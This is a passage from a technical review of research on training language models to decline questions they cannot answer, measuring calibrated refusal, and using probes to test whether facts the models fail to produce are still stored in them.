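This is the cost rule with c = a/(1 − a), and its break-even point is a, the accuracy of the original model. A wrong answer from Llama-2-7b-chat loses 1.17 points on TriviaQA and 0.41 on Natural Questions, where the original accuracy was 29.3%. The score therefore penalizes errors less on harder questions and for weaker models, although a false answer does a user no less harm in those cases. At c = 3, CRaFT's result on TriviaQA would be just below zero.

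By this score, CRaFT came first on TriviaQA for both models tested, with 23.3 for Llama-2 and 21.5 for Llama-3, compared with 19.7 and 18.8 for labels based on correctness alone. The gains carried over poorly to Natural Questions, where Llama-3 scored 0.4 with CRaFT and 5.0 with no training, only an instruction to say "I don't know" when it did not know.

### One model for several thresholds

A trainer can also avoid committing to one threshold. Cheng and colleagues combined their ten datasets, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and put an instruction before each question that stated a "knowledge expression confidence level", calculated as

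level = 1.1 − threshold.

Level 0.1 stands for the strictest threshold and level 1.0 for the most lenient. In an eleventh dataset, at level 0, every reply was a refusal.

A question that the model got right six times in ten appears 11 times in the combined data, with an answer at the six most lenient levels and a refusal at the other five. A question with no correct answers has a refusal at every level, and one with ten correct answers has a refusal only at level 0. The levels therefore matter mainly for maybe-known facts, for which the model learns both replies and the levels at which to give each.

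After training, a user can change the threshold by changing the instruction. At every threshold, the combined model had a higher truthful rate than a model fine-tuned for that threshold alone. At the strictest setting, the combined model reached 75.91% on TriviaQA, compared with 74.75% for the single-threshold model. Relabelled test questions matter less in this comparison because both models are scored against the same labels at each threshold.

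Later work has tried to get the same flexibility from reinforcement learning. A fixed penalty for errors builds in one threshold, which the user cannot adjust. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a model to answer or decline according to a confidence target in the prompt, like those that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. It notes that an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. Stating a target in the prompt is evidently not enough unless training rewards the model for following it.

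*KARL* (2026) avoids labels that go out of date. Its reward estimates whether a question is within the model's knowledge from the answers the model samples during training, so the questions need no labels beforehand, and a maybe-known question can be reclassified as the model improves. *KARL* also splits training into two stages, first exploring what the model can answer and then adjusting when it declines, to keep the model from collapsing early into a single behaviour.

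### States and rankings in place of two sides

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, give the middle a label of its own. They take six answers to each question at temperature 0.2, with a different solved example each time, and count the model as having the knowledge if at least one answer is correct. They then calculate the semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p(m) log p(m),

where p(m) is the total probability of the answers with meaning m. It is zero if all six answers mean the same thing.

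The two measurements give four states. If at least one answer is correct and the entropy is zero, all six should be correct, and the fact is known in the strict sense. If at least one is correct but the entropy is above zero, the fact is nearly always maybe known. If no answer is correct, zero entropy means the model repeats the same wrong answer, and entropy above zero means its wrong answers vary. Fang and Tang make a similar distinction. Dong and colleagues call both zero-entropy states "honest", even though in one of them the model gives the same wrong answer six times.

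The prompt describes the state in words, and the model is fine-tuned to give the gold answer whatever the state. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for correctness and another that depends on the state. When the model is in use, a separate model predicts the state from the question alone, so the six answers don't have to be generated.

On three sets of questions, Llama3-8B with fine-tuning alone correctly answered an average of 72.3% of the questions that counted as known. A comparable model given the measurements as numbers instead of words answered 70.2%. Reinforcement learning raised the 72.3% to 73.8%. These gains are modest and depend on a lenient definition of "known", which requires only one correct answer in six. Under the cost rule, that success rate would justify answering only if the penalty for an error were at most a fifth of a point. Sampling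 up to 12 answers instead of six did not noticeably improve the results.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of refusals that does not depend on a threshold, rather than training a model. Its Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the harder of two questions, and around 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Maybe-known facts do not have to be classed as known or unknown, because the model should decline them more often than known facts and less often than unknown ones.

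Calculating this directly would require many answers to each question, so Pan and colleagues estimate it from two runs. In the first, the model may decline to answer. In the second, it must answer the questions it declined. They count the wrong answers separately for the questions the model first declined and those it first answered, then find the correlation that best fits those counts, assuming that a bell-shaped joint distribution links the two hidden probabilities.

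They tested 16 models, and gave five of them four different prompts, some more cautious than others. The prompts greatly changed the number of refusals but had little effect on the index. Its standard deviation across prompts averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the refusal rate and 22% for the F-score, the summary score used with SimpleQA. The index varied most for Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the index averaged 0.48 for five models, so their refusals only partly followed difficulty.

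More cautious prompts raised the accuracy of the answers the models gave by making them attempt fewer questions. There was little sign that the models had become better at choosing which questions to attempt. A stricter threshold in training might work the same way, but Pan and colleagues changed only the prompts.

To score perfectly on the index, a model must become steadily more likely to refuse as its chance of error rises. Under the cost rule, a perfect model instead always answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and always declines when it is below. With a threshold of 0.75, it treats a fact that it gets right 80% of the time exactly like one it never gets wrong.

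## Whether "unknown" facts are really absent from the model

Every label so far depends on what a model produces. A fact counts as unknown if the model never produces the right answer, but the model may still have stored the fact. One way to check is to give the model the right answer and test whether it treats that answer differently from wrong ones.

### Ranking answers instead of producing them

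Gekhman and colleagues took this approach in *Inside-Out*, their study with 1,000 sampled answers per question. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each a score S for how likely it is to be right, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher S) / (all pairs).

A second measure, K*, equals 1 if K = 1 and 0 otherwise. It works like the strict rule for repeated answers, since a single wrongly ranked pair makes it 0.

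The score can come from the model's output probabilities. One such score is P(a|q), the probability that the model generates answer a when asked question q. Another adjusts that probability for the answer's length. A third is P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct.

The score can also come from the model's internal hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers, in this case whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with an internal score than with any output-based one.

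Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Google's Gemma-2-9B. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
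| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By P(a|q), "Volvo" scores higher than three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly, and its tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1. If the probe's score for "BMW Group" rose from 0.065 to 0.09, K would drop only to 7/8, but K* would drop to 0.

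The probe's highest score is 0.465, so judging each answer separately with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six. K measures only whether the right answers score higher than the wrong ones.

### How much more the probe finds

The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about four relations, such as a person's spouse. The candidates for each question were the greedy answer, the distinct answers among 1,000 samples, and the gold answer if the model had not produced it. Another language model graded the candidates.

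The probe gave a higher average K than any of the three output-based scores for every model and every kind of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as 40%. A K of 0.5 is no sign of knowledge, because a random order would also get half the pairs right.

P(True) was always the best output-based score, and it did especially well for Llama, which is why Llama's gap is small. Asking the model to check an answer therefore recovers, without a probe, some of the knowledge that sampling misses.

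Sampling produced no correct answer for 56% of the questions. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. Some of these may resemble the Volvo case, in which the model gave "Volvo" but never the gold answer, "Volvo Buses". Counting only cases where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the gold answer had a probability below 1% lowers the share to 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those for which every sample was wrong.

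Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the study's counts imply an average of more than 200 distinct candidates per spouse question, and a random order would rarely put the right one first. But the probe also failed to put the gold answer first for the other seven in eight questions, so it gives no reason to change most of the "unknown" labels.

Conversely, a lenient sampling rule counts some facts as known that K* does not. The models produced at least one correct answer to 44.3% of the questions, but the sampled answer that the probe scored highest was correct for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy answers. For about a fifth of the questions, then, the model had produced a correct answer but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were guesses.

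### What the probe may be reading

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. The model answered "yes" for all 1,200, although only half of the conclusions followed.

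They used the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well various scores separated valid from invalid conclusions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC resembles K, but it usually compares cases across a whole dataset, while K compares answers to the same question.

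A probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own raw scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUC of 0.89. This difference was mostly higher for valid conclusions, but it fell on the "yes" side for both valid and invalid ones, so moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the raw scores.

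A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the answers, and K depends only on the order. The figure to compare with that gap is the probe's remaining advantage in AUC, which was small in the logic test. The prompt in that test contained all the information the model needed, so the result may not apply to recalling facts.

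Another of their findings is more troubling for *Inside-Out*. When models wrote out conclusions themselves, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. *Inside-Out* compares its probe with output probabilities, but not with a text-only classifier. In the Volvo example, a rule that ranks answers higher if they share a word with the question would also get K = 1. Similarly, a shared surname might identify a spouse. Short names do offer fewer such clues than written-out conclusions, which often failed because they were incomplete.

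### The argument that the facts are missing

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about its bank of Arabic Wikipedia facts. It says that the unknown facts are absent from the models, rather than stored but not recalled, and gives two main pieces of evidence.

For 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, depending on the model, none of the eight attempts produced the gold answer. This adds little to the label, which already allows at most one correct answer in eight. A model would also fail all eight times on a fact it has stored but cannot produce.

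The second is a linear probe, which the team tested on three of the five models. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts its answer, and predicts whether the fact is known or unknown. Its AUC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. For Llama, this means a randomly chosen known fact would score higher than a randomly chosen unknown one about 95% of the time. The team made the task easier by leaving out weak facts and using only unknown facts for which the model gave no correct answers.

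The probe might be detecting features of the question rather than the model's knowledge. To check for this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its subject area, length and keywords. The Arabic study checked question length and page views separately, and neither had an AUC above 0.60. It also found that the probe had an AUC of about 0.5 at the model's input layer, but this cannot rule out that the probe recognises the subject area or the wording. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, which is normally the same formatting token for every question, so at the input layer that token contains no information about the question.

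The probe may also be detecting how obscure a fact is for language models in general. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes earlier work in which predictors trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes built for one model. In the Arabic study, 76% to 99% of the facts that one model did not know were also unknown to a model from another family, depending on the pair.

The team takes this agreement between models as a sign that their training data share a gap. However, most of the bank is unknown to every model, so the sets of unknown facts would overlap heavily by chance, and the observed overlap was only 1.1 to 1.6 times that level. Several models could also have stored the same facts but have trouble recalling them because the facts are rare in the training data.

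### Why the two results can both be right

The two studies used different facts and models, and their probes answer different questions.

| | *Inside-Out* | *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Four relations from Wikidata, in English | Arab culture, in Arabic and English |
| Models with probes | 7 to 9 billion parameters | 8 to 31 billion parameters |
| Answers sampled per question | 1,000 | 8 |
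| Input to the probe | Question and a proposed answer | Question only |
| What the probe separates | Right answers from wrong ones | Known facts from unknown ones |

A probe given only the question cannot show whether the model would recognise the answer. Suppose a model never produces the answers to 1,000 questions but has stored 130 of those answers. All 1,000 questions are labelled "unknown", so the probe is scored as correct when it classifies those 130 as unknown too. Its AUC could be 1 whether the model had stored 130 of the answers, all of them or none.

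Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe almost entirely on questions that the model could answer, pairing its correct greedy answer with a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. They feared that including many questions the model could not answer might teach the probe to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones instead of right answers from wrong ones.

The conflict is therefore mostly about interpretation. *Inside-Out* found a sign of stored knowledge for about one in eight facts that the models never produced. If the same share held for the Arabic bank, most of its unknown facts would still show no such sign, and the share may well be lower for facts this obscure. The Arabic study says that its unknown facts could reflect either a "storage gap or irrecoverable extraction", and that the difference doesn't matter in practice. That is reasonable for someone deciding when a system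 should search for an answer. The difference matters more to someone choosing training data, since the model might only need to get better at recalling a fact it already stores.

### P(True) as a rival to sampling

In the earlier SliCK study, a different team led by Gekhman found that P(True) was worse than SliCK at identifying unknown facts, because the fine-tuned model could answer many more of the facts labeled Unknown by P(True) than of those labeled by SliCK. They tried every P(True) threshold from 0 to 1, labeling a fact Unknown if the P(True) of its gold answer fell below the threshold.

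A badly placed threshold therefore can't explain the result. P(True) ranked the facts less well by the team's standard, which was the model's accuracy after fine-tuning.

But this standard favours SliCK because it tests whether the fine-tuned model can produce the answer, which is close to what SliCK measures. If a model recognises an answer but can never produce it, P(True) will tend to class the fact as known and SliCK will class it as Unknown. The model will then fail the question after fine-tuning, which makes SliCK's classification look more accurate.

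The comparison also used P(True) in a weaker form than *Inside-Out* did, because it scored only the gold answer. For the Volvo question, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both score 0.98. The gold answer's score would make the fact known at almost any threshold, but it is poor evidence that the model knows who makes the bus. Comparing the gold answer with wrong answers to the same question, as K does, would be a better test of P(True).

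### What the check after fine-tuning can show

The SliCK team's main evidence for the Unknown label is that fine-tuned models almost never answered Unknown questions correctly. Across the five training datasets, accuracy on the Unknown test facts ranged from 0.4% to 1.8% at early stopping and from 0.7% to 3.2% after 50 epochs.

A high score would have shown that many of the labels were wrong. The low score makes it unlikely that the model failed on these questions only because it was unfamiliar with their format. But the test still measures only whether the model can produce the answer, so the model would fail on a fact it has stored but cannot retrieve, both before and after fine-tuning. The SliCK paper leaves open whether unknown facts are still present in the model's parameters.

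The share of wrong labels could be higher than 3.2%, since that is the best result of a single fine-tuned model and different models may have answered different facts correctly. It could also be lower, because some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The 3.2% came from the model trained for 50 epochs on Unknown facts, which had become much worse at questions it used to answer reliably, and it would be odd if the same training had uncovered more stored knowledge.

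A model can also answer wrongly after fine-tuning for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but got wrong afterwards under exact match. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer, and a prompt with four solved examples recovered 90% of the correct answers. This problem is less likely to have affected SliCK, because its models had trained on short answers in the same format as the test.

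Exact match may have labelled some facts Unknown only because the model worded the answer differently. In *Inside-Out*, the models never produced the exact gold answer to 64% of the questions, but the share with no correct answer fell to 56% when a grader accepted other wordings. On those questions, exact match would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of the facts it labelled unknown. The error in SliCK was probably smaller, because its prompts showed the model the expected form of the answer.

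### Stored facts that need a better cue

Later studies have looked for stored facts without using hidden states. Calderon and colleagues test whether a fact is stored by giving the model the passage that originally came before it. They suggest that knowledge that seems hidden may only need the right context. Their results for rare facts support this. With Gemini-3-Pro, 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages counted as stored, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning, the model could recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

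They also tested recognition, using multiple-choice questions with four options. In this format, reversed questions were no harder than the original ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. This test resembles the one behind K but is much easier to pass, because there are only three wrong answers to beat.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller cue, the first token of the gold answer. Supplying this token corrected a large share of the errors across 16 models and seven languages. The paper concludes that the models often store the answer but start it with the wrong token. But the first token also makes guessing easier. A model that has stored nothing about the capital of Toledo District might still complete "Punta" with "Gorda", because that place name appeared elsewhere in its training data. A Wikipedia passage can also contain clues, although Calderon and colleagues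 tried to choose facts that a reader could not guess from it.

How often "unknown" means "absent" seems to depend strongly on the model. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. In larger models, more of the errors involved stored facts. The same test could help settle the question for the Arabic bank, which records the Wikipedia sentence behind each fact. If a model failed all eight direct questions but could complete the article's text with the right answer, the fact would be stored but hard to retrieve.
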